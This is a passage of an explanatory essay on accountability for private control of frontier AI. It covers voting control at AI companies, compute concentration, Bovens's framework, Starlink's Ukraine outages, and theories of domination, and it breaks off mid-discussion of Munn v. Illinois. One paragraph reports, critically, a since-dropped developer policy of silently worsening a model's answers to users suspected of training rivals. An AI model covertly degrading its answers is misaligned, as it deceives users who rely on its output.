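# Accountability for private control of powerful technologies: newspapers, manuscripts and frontier AI

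## What concentrated private control is

Concentrated private control is the power of one or a few people or organizations outside the state to make the decisions about building, sharing and using something that many others depend on. A newspaper's owner can appoint and dismiss its editor, and so influence what its readers learn. The editors of the Dead Sea Scrolls, ancient Jewish manuscripts found in desert caves from 1947 onward, decided for decades which other scholars could see the unpublished fragments. A frontier AI developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available, decides when to release a model that hundreds of millions of people may use and what that model will refuse to do.

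People who depend on such holders have long wanted them to answer to an outside body, whether a court, a regulator or a profession. How to achieve this depends on what the holder controls. Control can be over at least four things: votes in the company, custody of the thing itself, the terms on which others may use it, and the supply of what the holder needs.

### Four kinds of control

Control of a company ordinarily means control of its shareholder votes. Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive. But votes need not be proportional to money invested. Many technology companies issue "dual-class" shares, in which one class carries more votes than the other, and founders keep the class with more votes. According to *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* (2024), a report from the British think tank Common Wealth, companies with dual-class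 shares made up less than 15 per cent of technology listings until 2005 and more than 40 per cent in every year of the 2020s up to the report's publication.

Custody means holding the thing itself. The scroll editors had power because they kept the fragments in their workroom and other scholars out, though they never owned the manuscripts and had no company shares to vote. The AI equivalent is holding the file that contains a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the weights of their powerful models and sell access to the models, as Banyan Hill's investor newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, explains. Developers of "open-weight" models publish the file, so customers can run it on their own machines and retrain it on their own data.

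A holder can keep custody and still share power over the terms of use. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude, Anthropic's model, through their cloud services. Anthropic pays for the computers behind those sales and gives the cloud companies part of the revenue, but may be unable to move the computers to other work.

That last point comes from *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Cloud companies own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and in 2026 it added CoreWeave and SpaceX. Two of Anthropic's suppliers are also its rivals, since Google owns the laboratory Google DeepMind and SpaceX owns xAI, which makes the Grok models. The SpaceX contract is worth $1.25 billion a month, according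 to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), or $15 billion a year.

AI firms' suppliers often invest in them too. *The interlinked AI business empire and its economics*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, studied investment deals among AI firms. About 16 per cent of the deals, accounting for 46 per cent of the total value, were between firms that also buy from or sell to each other.

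How much power a supplier gains from this is disputed. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and cloud supplier, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and Altman was reinstated five days after his dismissal. Common Wealth took this as proof that OpenAI was a satellite of Microsoft. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (October 2026) extended the argument to the whole industry, arguing that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon make money whichever model a customer picks, while a model developer's income depends on customers picking its own.

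The argument is weaker against any single supplier than against the group. OpenAI now rents from at least three companies, and a supplier with a contract worth $15 billion a year has its own reasons to keep OpenAI as a customer. Refusing the next expansion is a more realistic threat than cutting off existing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that rate of growth, a refusal would affect the company within months.

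### What makes a technology powerful

Outsiders have a stake in how the holder of a technology behaves when many people depend on it, when they have few substitutes, and when errors are hard to undo. A bakery's recipes rank low on all three, so people don't expect the bakery to account for them. A city newspaper has many readers, but most of them can find another source, and the editor can print a correction the next day, though that helps little if the false story ran on the eve of an election. Few people depended on the scrolls, but an unpublished fragment had no substitute, and a scholar who died before it was published never got to read it.

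Many people depend on frontier AI, and OpenAI alone serves around a billion. Errors are hard to undo because a developer can withdraw a model but cannot reverse what people have already done with it. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can withdraw it.

Substitutes are harder to judge. Microsoft and Meta both cut their internal use of Claude over the past year in favour of their own systems, so a very large customer can switch. Smaller customers can use open-weight models. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) argues that the structure of the market is not settled and sketches four futures, which depend on whether models become interchangeable and whether they stay expensive to build. In one of them, capable AI resembles a medicine after its patent has expired. In October 2026, the Decentralization Research Center mapped nearly thirty working alternatives to the large companies' systems. It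 found that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but that alternatives exist everywhere else. The case for treating frontier AI as powerful in this sense is therefore strong for late 2026 but could weaken.

### Who builds frontier models, and who holds the votes

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its weights until it predicts text well and then performs the tasks its makers set. More computation has generally produced more capable models, so lawmakers use computation as a rough marker of the frontier. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) summarises California's law, which defines a frontier model as a broadly usable model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later adjustments. The law places extra duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An Nvidia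 H100, the chip analysts use as a yardstick, performs at most 1,979 trillion simple operations a second. At that speed, one chip would need about 1,600 years to reach the threshold, and 10,000 chips would need about two months.

Few companies can pay for that. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers roughly five to eight companies. Epoch AI tracks five of the leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI arm. Chinese developers such as Z.ai are some months behind. The ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, worried in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* that decisions in "a handful of boardrooms" could shape the course of AI worldwide. At three of the five companies Epoch AI tracks, one or two people choose the board.

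Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held 27.4 and 25.3 per cent of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, in April 2026, or 52.7 per cent together, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). Their Class B shares carry ten votes each, while Class A shares carry one and Class C shares carry none. According to Common Wealth, the pair's Class B shares made up about 6 per cent of all Alphabet shares at the end of 2023 but gave them 51.5 per cent of the votes.

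Mark Zuckerberg has a larger majority at Meta. On 1 April he held 60.8 per cent of the votes but 13.5 per cent of the shares, about 342 million of 2,538 million, according to the company's proxy statement (Meta, 2026). Shareholders put ten proposals on the 2026 ballot, including a request for an annual report on the risks of improper data use in Meta's AI. The board recommended voting against all ten, and Zuckerberg's votes alone are enough to defeat any of them.

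SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. The prospectus, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), estimated that Elon Musk would hold about 82.3 per cent of the votes after the sale if the banks running it bought all the extra shares on offer, which they did. Musk's Class B shares alone let him elect a majority of the board. Stock exchanges exempt companies with a controlling shareholder from some governance rules, and SpaceX told investors that it would rely on these exemptions.

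Anthropic and OpenAI have a different structure, in which a trust and a non-profit foundation respectively have a say over the board.

### The five decisions

Votes settle who is in charge. What the people in charge then decide, largely alone, falls under five heads.

*Training and release.* In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it, and critics called the understanding a cartel. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* compared the call with Anthropic's releases of Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October. These launches do not prove that anyone broke the understanding, since a cheaper model does not necessarily advance the frontier, but the companies alone judged what counted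 as slowing down.

*Who gets access.* On 7 October OpenAI began rolling out a new GPT-6 interface for ChatGPT. Paying customers got it first, and free users had to wait.

*Permitted uses.* A developer decides what customers and partners may do with its model, including whether they may resell it. OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their agreement in April 2026, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI no longer receives a share of the revenue when Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Businesses that buy the models through Microsoft depend on that agreement but had no part in negotiating it.

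*How models behave.* On 8 October, Google Cloud announced a Gemini agent for the workplace that plans work and connects to a customer's business systems. Google chooses how far such an agent goes without asking a person, and it makes this design choice before any customer adjusts a setting.

*Changes to the developer's own rules.* Amodei's essay also asked for outside evaluators with access close to an employee's. Altman replied on X that OpenAI would "do the same". That single post changed OpenAI's policy on a serious matter, and another could reverse it.

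### Why market share does not measure this power

Competition authorities have a standard tool for concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share of a market. For four firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

A monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 3.3. Squaring the market shares gives the large firms most of the weight. The leader accounts for more than half of the score of 3,000 and the smallest firm for a thirtieth.

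The same sum can be calculated for frontier AI using computing capacity instead of sales. The capacities below are Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025, in units of one H100 chip.

| Developer | Capacity | Share of the five (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4 | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8 | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4 | 377 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 16.3 | 264 |
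| SpaceX (xAI) | 615,000 | 10.0 | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100 | 2,219 |

An index of about 2,200 is what a market of four or five equal firms would have. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* reports that the five firms use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. If the market is defined as all of that capacity, their combined contribution to the index falls below 560 points, even though the same firms still make the same five decisions.

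Closed developers' market share also depends on how it is measured. The software company Vercel runs a service through which programmers reach hundreds of models. In September 2026, open-weight models handled 71 per cent of the text on that service but accounted for 23 per cent of the spending, so closed developers had a minority of the use and a large majority of the spending. Banyan Hill, which reported the figures, cautions that they cover one platform.

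Shares of any kind also leave out power that does not come from sales. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) distinguishes economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power. The list is useful whether or not one accepts the paper's larger claim that some AI systems now count as actors in society alongside states and companies. A newspaper with a small circulation that every minister reads has far more narrative power than its sales suggest.

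Suppose that the smallest firm in the four-firm example, the one with 10 per cent, has the only model that can find hidden flaws in the software that hospitals and power stations run on. Its rivals sell far more writing and coding help. If the small firm doubles its price, turns away a whole country's hospitals or shuts the model down, those customers have no other supplier. The index is 3,000, the same as it would be if all four firms could find these flaws equally well.

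An antitrust economist could reasonably draw the market around that one capability, which would put the small firm's share at 100 per cent and the index at 10,000. But the economist would first have to know which capability is critical and that nobody else has it, and sales figures don't include either fact. The monopoly may also be brief. In October 2026 the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. During those months, a closed developer may be the only one deciding who can use such a capability. After that, anyone can download something close to it, so no one controls who uses it.

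## What it means to be held to account

If a developer alone decides who may use a dangerous capability and decides badly, it matters whether anyone can make the company explain itself and can act on the answer. People use the word "accountability" for this and for much else, so a narrow definition helps. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 paper by Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

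A forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. It doesn't have to be the source of the actor's power, since judges rule on officials they didn't appoint. The actor must feel some obligation to come forward, even if only an informal one. A press release to the general public doesn't count as accountability, because it isn't addressed to anyone who can respond.

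Bovens divides accountability into three stages. The actor first tells the forum what it did and, after a failure, why. The forum then questions the actor about whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and consequences may follow. Some scholars think the first two stages are enough, but Bovens requires the possibility of a sanction, since without it the actor is only volunteering information. The forum need not impose a sanction, or even have the power to. Many ombudsmen can't enforce their findings, but they can publish them, and a parliament can then put pressure on the minister.

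The three stages translate into three questions, which make up the three-part test:

1. What can the forum see?
2. Can it demand reasons?
3. What can it do if dissatisfied?

Answering these questions requires naming the forum first. "The public" is usually a poor candidate. Bovens doubts that citizens' panels and interest groups are full forums, because they often cannot judge or sanction anyone. The actor can be hard to identify too. A large organisation's decision passes through so many people that outsiders can't tell who made it, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can respond by holding to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, every member, or each individual for their own part.

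Bovens had public authorities in mind, but the definition works equally well for a company.

### What accountability is not

In everyday speech, calling an official "accountable" is praise, meaning that the official is open, fair and responsive. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) separates this sense, accountability as a virtue, from accountability as a mechanism. People disagree about what the virtue requires. In an exchange around 1940, the political scientist Herman Finer held that a civil servant's first duty was to obey the government of the day, while Carl Friedrich thought it was to respond to the needs of the community. They could therefore have reached opposite judgments of the same official. Whether a mechanism exists is easier to settle, because one can look for the forum and list its powers.

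Accountability as a virtue also has political uses. Bovens cites a survey of the US Congress between 2001 and 2006, which found that 50 to 70 bills proposed in each two-year term had "accountability" in the title. Most of these bills hardly used the word again.

Four other things resemble accountability, and each can exist without it. Transparency is the easiest to confuse with it. In 2024 the public knew that OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future, more capable AI, and that senior safety researchers had left, but no outside body could call the company in to explain.

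A person or company can also be responsible, in the sense of taking their duties seriously, without answering to anyone. Frontier AI developers have built testing programmes and set danger thresholds that no law required, and they can revise both when they like.

Control is broader than accountability. A cloud company that declines to rent Anthropic more computers limits what Anthropic can do, but it need not ask Anthropic to justify anything, and its reasons may be purely commercial.

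Competition is the most contentious of the four. When Microsoft and Meta cut their internal use of Claude, Anthropic lost business, which is a consequence. But a departing customer doesn't have to ask for reasons, and people who never bought the product can't take their business elsewhere. On Bovens's definition, a market therefore supplies the third stage, consequences, without the second, questioning. Two American political scientists use a less strict definition and list the market among the mechanisms of accountability.

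### Answering to whom

Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, distinguished two models of accountability. In the delegation model, power-holders answer to those who entrusted them with power. In the participation model, they answer to those whom their decisions affect. The distinction helped explain a disagreement over global institutions such as the World Bank, which critics called unaccountable while its officials felt closely supervised. Governments created the Bank and fund it, so under the delegation model it should answer to them, and the US Treasury has great influence. Under the participation model, it should answer to poor people in the countries where it lends. In a national democracy the two models rarely conflict, because voters both confer power and live with the results.

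The delegation and participation models give a frontier AI developer very different forums. Under the delegation model, the forum for Google DeepMind's conduct is Alphabet's shareholders, which in practice means Larry Page and Sergey Brin. At Meta it means Mark Zuckerberg, who as chief executive is also the actor. Under the participation model, the forum would include the people who use a developer's AI and many who don't, such as a hospital's patients when someone uses the AI to attack the hospital's computers.

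Each model has a weakness here. Delegation leaves out nearly everyone with something to lose. Grant and Keohane point out that nobody representing the wider world ever authorised multinational companies to act, so looking only for delegated power misses how little they answer for. Participation sets no natural limit on who can take part. If being affected were enough, they note, anyone who buys petrol could claim a seat at OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. They suggest partial solutions, such as treating the people subject to a particular rule as the affected group, or letting the public comment on drafts. Some philosophers use non-domination, the idea that nobody should hold unchecked power over others, to answer the separate question of whether those affected have a moral claim on a private owner.

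Grant and Keohane also identify seven mechanisms that already operate in world politics. The first four in the table rest mainly on delegation and the last three on participation. The right-hand column applies them to AI.

| Mechanism | Who holds the actor to account | Cost to the actor | Possible form for a frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors in the same organisation | Damaged career | The board dismisses the chief executive |
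| Supervisory | Another organisation acting as principal | Narrower powers, loss of office | A parent company overrules its laboratory |
| Fiscal | Funders | Smaller budget | An investor withholds the next payment |
| Legal | Courts | Anything from restrictions to criminal penalties | A court penalises a breach of California's frontier AI law |
| Market | Investors and customers | Lost sales, costlier capital | Large customers move to a rival |
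| Peer | Similar organisations | Lost support and connections | Other laboratories stop cooperating |
| Public reputational | Peers and the general public | Lost prestige | Critics attack a weakened safety policy |

OpenAI's board used the hierarchical mechanism when it fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back as chief executive five days later. Grant and Keohane expect the market and reputation to be the main constraints on companies, and to constrain consumer brands more than lesser-known firms. If they are right, a developer with a famous chatbot has more to fear from a scandal than one whose model runs unseen inside other companies' products, even if the second model does as much damage.

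### When the account comes too late

All seven mechanisms work after the event. Grant and Keohane make this part of the definition of accountability. In the US Constitution, they class impeachment as accountability because Congress judges what an official has already done, and the president's veto as a check because it stops a law from taking effect. Bovens agrees that accountability looks backwards, but counts a forum's power to block a decision among the possible consequences. A committee of the Danish parliament, for example, questions ministers before they travel to Brussels and can make them change their position if it finds their case weak.

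Judgement after the event can influence conduct beforehand, because people behave differently when they expect to be questioned. This works when the actor expects to be found out, expects to be around to face the penalty, and cares about it. Even then, it only makes a bad decision less likely. If the actor makes that decision anyway, the forum can punish them and perhaps order compensation, which is tolerable when the harm is an overcharge but much less so when it is an epidemic.

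The five decisions differ in how easily they can be reversed. A developer that unfairly refuses a customer access can restore it the following week, though the customer may have lost money in between. If a developer publishes a model's weights, a regulator that objects a month later cannot order a useful remedy. For decisions like this, someone outside the developer has to see the plan and be able to object before the developer acts. In the strongest version, the outsider has stop authority, the power to halt a training run or a release.

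A forum that checks decisions in advance has to judge a forecast instead of a record, and it delays good decisions along with bad ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reduces the delay for medical devices that contain AI by letting the maker agree in advance on a range of permitted changes. The maker then needs a new review only for changes outside that range.

### A hard case: Starlink in Ukraine

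In war, there is little time to hold decision-makers to account afterwards. Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Reports describe two decisions Musk made that September, and the evidence for each is different.

The first concerned Crimea, which Russia had occupied since 2014. Ukraine planned to attack Russian warships at Sevastopol with naval drones. In a 2023 biography, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had ordered Starlink's coverage off to stop the attack. Musk denied it and said he had refused an emergency request to switch coverage on (Snopes, 2023). Isaacson conceded the mistake in a post reproduced by Fortune (2023), but his correction relied on what Musk "now says". The Washington Post's correction, quoted in Jalopnik's *Musk Turned Off Starlink In Crimea Before Ukraine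 Attack On Russia*, states that Musk had already disabled coverage within 100 km of the Crimean coast, while Musk has said there was never any coverage there. Both versions agree that Ukraine asked for coverage and that Musk refused because he feared a Russian nuclear response.

The second decision is more serious, but the evidence for it is less certain. *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), a Reuters investigation from July 2025 published by the Daily Asian Age, reported that Musk had ordered a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson while Ukrainian troops were advancing there. Three people familiar with the order described it and said that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Ukrainian soldiers and officials separately described a blackout in which drones went dark and artillery units struggled to aim. A military official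 blamed the outage for a failed encirclement at the town of Beryslav, which Ukraine later recaptured. SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" without identifying an error, and Musk had written on X a few months earlier that the company "would never do such a thing". Reuters could not establish what prompted the order, its exact date or how long the outage lasted. The blackout is therefore well supported, but the evidence that Musk ordered it comes from three unnamed sources, whose accounts agree.

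Ukraine's government and the US Congress are the most plausible forums, Ukraine because its soldiers were affected and Congress because SpaceX is an American company. Neither had much information. Ukrainian officials telephoned the Pentagon during the Kherson outage and got few explanations, and troops couldn't tell whether they were facing a fault, sabotage or a decision. Journalists made the alleged order public almost three years later.

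Neither forum obtained reasons on its own terms. Musk explained his refusal over Crimea on X, which he owns. Senator Jeanne Shaheen asked administration officials in classified briefings who controlled the use of Starlink in Ukraine and got no answer, according to Dennis (2023), who also reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee was not yet opening a formal investigation. Shaheen and two colleagues then put their questions in a letter to the defence secretary, not to Musk, as Elizabeth Warren's office announced in *Senators Warren, Shaheen, Duckworth Seek Answers from Department of Defense* (2023). Where Musk gave his reasons matters because, as Alpert (2026) observes in *Musk's meddling in Ukraine's Starlink is a warning to every country*, lying to Congress is a crime and lying on your own social media platform is not.

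As for consequences, the United States was not paying for Starlink's service in Ukraine when Musk turned down the Crimean request, so it had no payment for it to withhold. Ukraine could have stopped using the service, but that would have cut off its own army. The Pentagon was paying by September 2023, when, Fortune reported, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall raised the question of whether future contracts should state explicitly that the military might use a service in war. Such a clause would have been a check agreed in advance. But the government and SpaceX depended on each other. By 2025 SpaceX held about $22 billion in US government contracts, and when Musk threatened during a quarrel with President Trump to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts, the government's own lawyers had to work out whether the threat counted as notice to end the contract.

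So the 2022 decisions fail all three parts of the test, but that doesn't make them wrong. Some senior American officials shared Musk's fear of nuclear escalation, and a businessman has a reasonable claim not to be forced to take part in another country's attack. That claim is much stronger for Crimea, where Musk declined to provide something new, than for Kherson, where soldiers were already relying on the service. Cutting them off without warning is hard to defend, even if his fear was sincere.

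The contracts had changed little by October 2026. Ukraine was by then also using Starshield, SpaceX's military version of Starlink, under contracts with the Pentagon. According to Pitsuriak's *Musk said that Ukraine allegedly violated the terms of use of "Starlink* (2026), SpaceX restricted Starshield without warning on the night of 14 October. Terminals lost their connection above about 160 km/h, which hampered the drones Ukraine uses to intercept Russian ones. Musk said that the US military and ultimately the president set Starshield's limits. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that his department had issued no directive, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that the government doesn't control a private company's decisions. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's Starshield access is still crippled* (2026) adds that the Wall Street Journal traced the order to Musk and Reuters to the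 White House, and that Ukraine's embassy had asked both the Pentagon and SpaceX and received no useful answer. This is the problem of many hands, spread across a company and a government, and even a forum with full powers would first have to find out whom to question.

Zelenskyy announced on 24 October that service was back to its earlier speeds. The same day, Musk accused Ukraine's military of using ordinary Starlink for offensive drone strikes and said that "that loophole was closed last week", but did not say who had closed it (KJZZ, *Musk says SpaceX did restrict Starlink*, 2026). He described the service as limited to civilian or defensive use. The published terms also exclude defensive weaponry (Silverman, *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*, 2026). SpaceX wrote the rule, and its chief executive interpreted it and decided that Ukraine had broken it.

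### Rating the arrangements for AI

The Starlink example covers only one company and one war. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies Bovens's three conditions and five other standards from political theory to AI, rating six oversight arrangements from "strong" to "failing". The five other standards are legitimacy (whether those bound by decisions could accept the reasons for them), corrigibility (whether outsiders can correct or halt a system), non-domination (whether affected people can contest decisions), subsidiarity (whether decisions are made at the lowest level that can handle them) and resilience (whether the arrangement survives the failure of one part).

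| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that predicts reoffending, used in US sentencing | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| FDA regulation of medical AI | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
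| International nuclear inspection, as a model for AI | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
| UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| Developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

The FDA is rated "strong" on accountability because it reviews evidence before a sale, makes companies report problems and can withdraw a device. Rost judges that voluntary commitments fail all three of Bovens's conditions. Developers choose what to disclose, and no body can require them to justify a safety decision or penalise them for a bad one. Rost's example is Anthropic's May 2025 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. Outside observers thought the revision weakened several commitments,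 and no external body could object.

The result for voluntary commitments is hard to dispute, since a promise that its maker can rewrite alone has, almost by definition, no forum. Other ratings are less certain. Rost devised the framework and was the only rater, and acknowledges that another analyst could reasonably differ on borderline cases. The accountability column also seems to mix the accountability of overseers with that of developers. The UK institute gets "adequate" partly because it publishes reports and Parliament scrutinises it, but that concerns the institute's own accountability. Developers can still refuse it access to a model, and it cannot block a release.

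Rost acknowledges a deeper limitation of the sample. Oversight looks weakest for the most capable AI systems, but those systems also have the newest and least binding arrangements. The FDA dates from 1906 and the first of the voluntary commitments from 2023. Six cases can't show whether powerful AI makes oversight ineffective or whether nobody has yet built strong oversight for it. A frontier system would be evidence against the first explanation if its overseers could see what its developer did, demand reasons and order changes.

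## Whether private owners owe the public an account

A company can keep every law, satisfy its shareholders and still make decisions that change strangers' lives. The case that it owes those strangers an explanation can be set out in four steps:

1. The holder can change other people's vital interests at its own discretion.
2. Such power is legitimate only if the people subject to it can contest it.
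3. Markets, property law and ordinary law do not let them contest it.
4. So an outside forum is owed to them.

Step 4 also assumes that nobody can remove the power without unacceptable harm. If a government could break up the holder, or if rivals could soon offer the same thing, people would need a forum much less. Some critics of AI regulation believe power over AI can be removed in these ways, so they can accept the stated premises and still reject the conclusion.

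### Discretion over vital interests

The first premise requires both a large stake and freedom to decide. The owner of a city's only bridge affects everyone who crosses it, but has little discretion if the law fixes the toll and forbids closure. A café owner can turn a customer away on a whim, but the customer loses almost nothing.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen the company's AI responses to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected that the company was changing the model's behaviour without telling anyone. Konwinski thinks the policy was a mistake, but he is more troubled that Anthropic treated the decision as its own to make. Casual users had little at stake, but a researcher relying on the answers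 could have lost months of work.

### Why a good owner is not enough

The second premise comes from republicanism, a tradition of political thought that goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Roman writers contrasted the free citizen with the slave. A slave with a kind master might never receive a harsh order, but only because the master chose not to give one. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit calls this dependence domination. One agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices more or less at will, even if it never does. Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, or misleading someone about it, so silently worsening answers would qualify.

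The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared freedom to a set of open doors. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who could shut any of them and never does, so everyone walks through freely, but only with the doorkeeper's permission.

Consider again the company with the only AI model that can find the flaws in hospital software, and suppose its owner always decides well and gives access at a fair price to every hospital that asks. No hospital has lost anything, but all of them would lose the service if the owner changed their mind, so they have a reason not to annoy the owner. People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A hospital director who hesitates to criticise the company in public fails it, however generous the company has been.

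Pettit applies this only to the "basic liberties", the choices people need in order to live as equals in their own society, such as speaking, moving house or changing jobs. He does not demand complete protection, and people may need no legal remedy where the possible penalty is trivial or where social norms reliably restrain the powerful.

In *Private Government* (2017), the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson finds a similar kind of power inside companies. She argues that a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish disobedience, and that it is private when those it governs have no say in it. Maden (2026) quotes Anderson's conclusion that most American workplaces are "dictatorships". Employees can resign, but most can only move to another workplace run the same way. The comparison with AI developers is partial, because they do not give their customers orders,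 and closing a customer's account is milder than dismissing an employee. It is closer for a small firm that has built its product around one model and must accept each change of terms or start again.

Niko Kolodny, a political philosopher, objects that domination in Pettit's sense is everywhere. Any large enough group of neighbours could overpower you if they all decided to, so no law could make you free. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) replies that an existing agent having power over you is different from the possibility that such an agent might form. Neighbours who have never thought of acting together are not yet an agent. Whether or not this reply works for crowds, a company is already organised and knows what it can do.

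Kolodny's own theory is harder to dismiss. It holds that what people rightly resent is ranking beneath another person. If so, a powerful person can put things right by not exploiting the advantage, and a company cannot rank above anyone because it is not a person. Pettit thinks this permits too much, because a husband whom the law gives power over his wife still has that power even if he sincerely regrets it.

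The two theories disagree about an owner who always decides well, and intuitions about that case differ. Someone who thinks the hospitals have no complaint against such an owner should reject premise 2 as Pettit would defend it. But a weaker version of the premise would be enough for the argument. Nobody outside the company can be sure that the owner always decides well, and owners sell their companies, die and change their minds. The hospitals therefore need a way to check the owner's decisions and object to them, even if the owner's power is not in itself a wrong to them.

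### Owners, shareholders and the law

The economist Milton Friedman had a different account of what makes business power legitimate. In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), he argues that an executive is an employee of the company's owners and should generally make them as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. In an ideal free market, he says, nobody can coerce anybody, so everyone who deals with a company does so voluntarily. An executive who holds down prices to fight inflation is spending other people's money on a public purpose, which Friedman likens to taxing them without their consent.

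Friedman's argument is a weaker defence for a frontier AI developer than it seems. It assumes open competition and the consent of those who deal with the company, but a model affects many people who have never dealt with its developer. Friedman also says that executives who pursue social goals become, in effect, civil servants, who "must be selected through a political process". A developer that withholds a model from some customers to protect the public is pursuing a social goal, so on Friedman's reasoning it should either stop or answer to political institutions.

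Friedman would probably have preferred legislators to write a rule and companies to obey it, which is compatible with an outside forum. But companies have no such rule to obey until it is written, and they play a part in writing it. In a post on X in August 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had supported California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and had objected to the lower revenue and cost threshold in an earlier bill. Companies are entitled to lobby, but their lobbying means that the law is not a wholly independent check on them.

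### What shareholders and property law leave out

Friedman's executive at least answers to the owners, but in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that managers of large American companies often did not. Means's *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931) had distinguished five forms of control: complete ownership, a majority of the shares, a legal device, a minority holding, and control by management. Under management control, the managers run the company with hardly any stake in it. As Dissent's *The Corporation in America* summarises the 1932 book, shareholders' only real power is then to sell, and the fear that they will sell restrains managers very imperfectly.

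Several papers in the 2000s questioned whether ownership of American companies had ever been as dispersed as Berle and Means believed. Cheffins and Bank (2009), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, surveyed the history and found a mixed pattern, but still considered the separation of ownership from control to be an appropriate reference point.

The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold a majority of the votes, which puts both companies in the category of control by legal device. The other shareholders own part of the company but don't control it. If they disliked a decision about a model's release, they could sell their shares, but the founders would remain in charge. Even a company that obeyed its shareholders would answer to people who mostly want a return on their money. Tsuk (2005) observes that corporate lawyers remember Berle and Means's book for the split between owners and managers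 and forget that it was also a warning about corporate power.

The US Supreme Court ruled in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) that owners may not always do as they like with their property. Grain from seven or eight western states passed through Chicago's warehouses on its way east. According to the opinion, which Justia reproduces, nine firms controlled all fourteen warehouses and agreed their prices each year. An Illinois law of 1871 capped storage charges at two cents a bushel for the first thirty days. Munn & Scott charged more and operated without a licence. It was fined $100 and challenged the fine as a seizure of its property.

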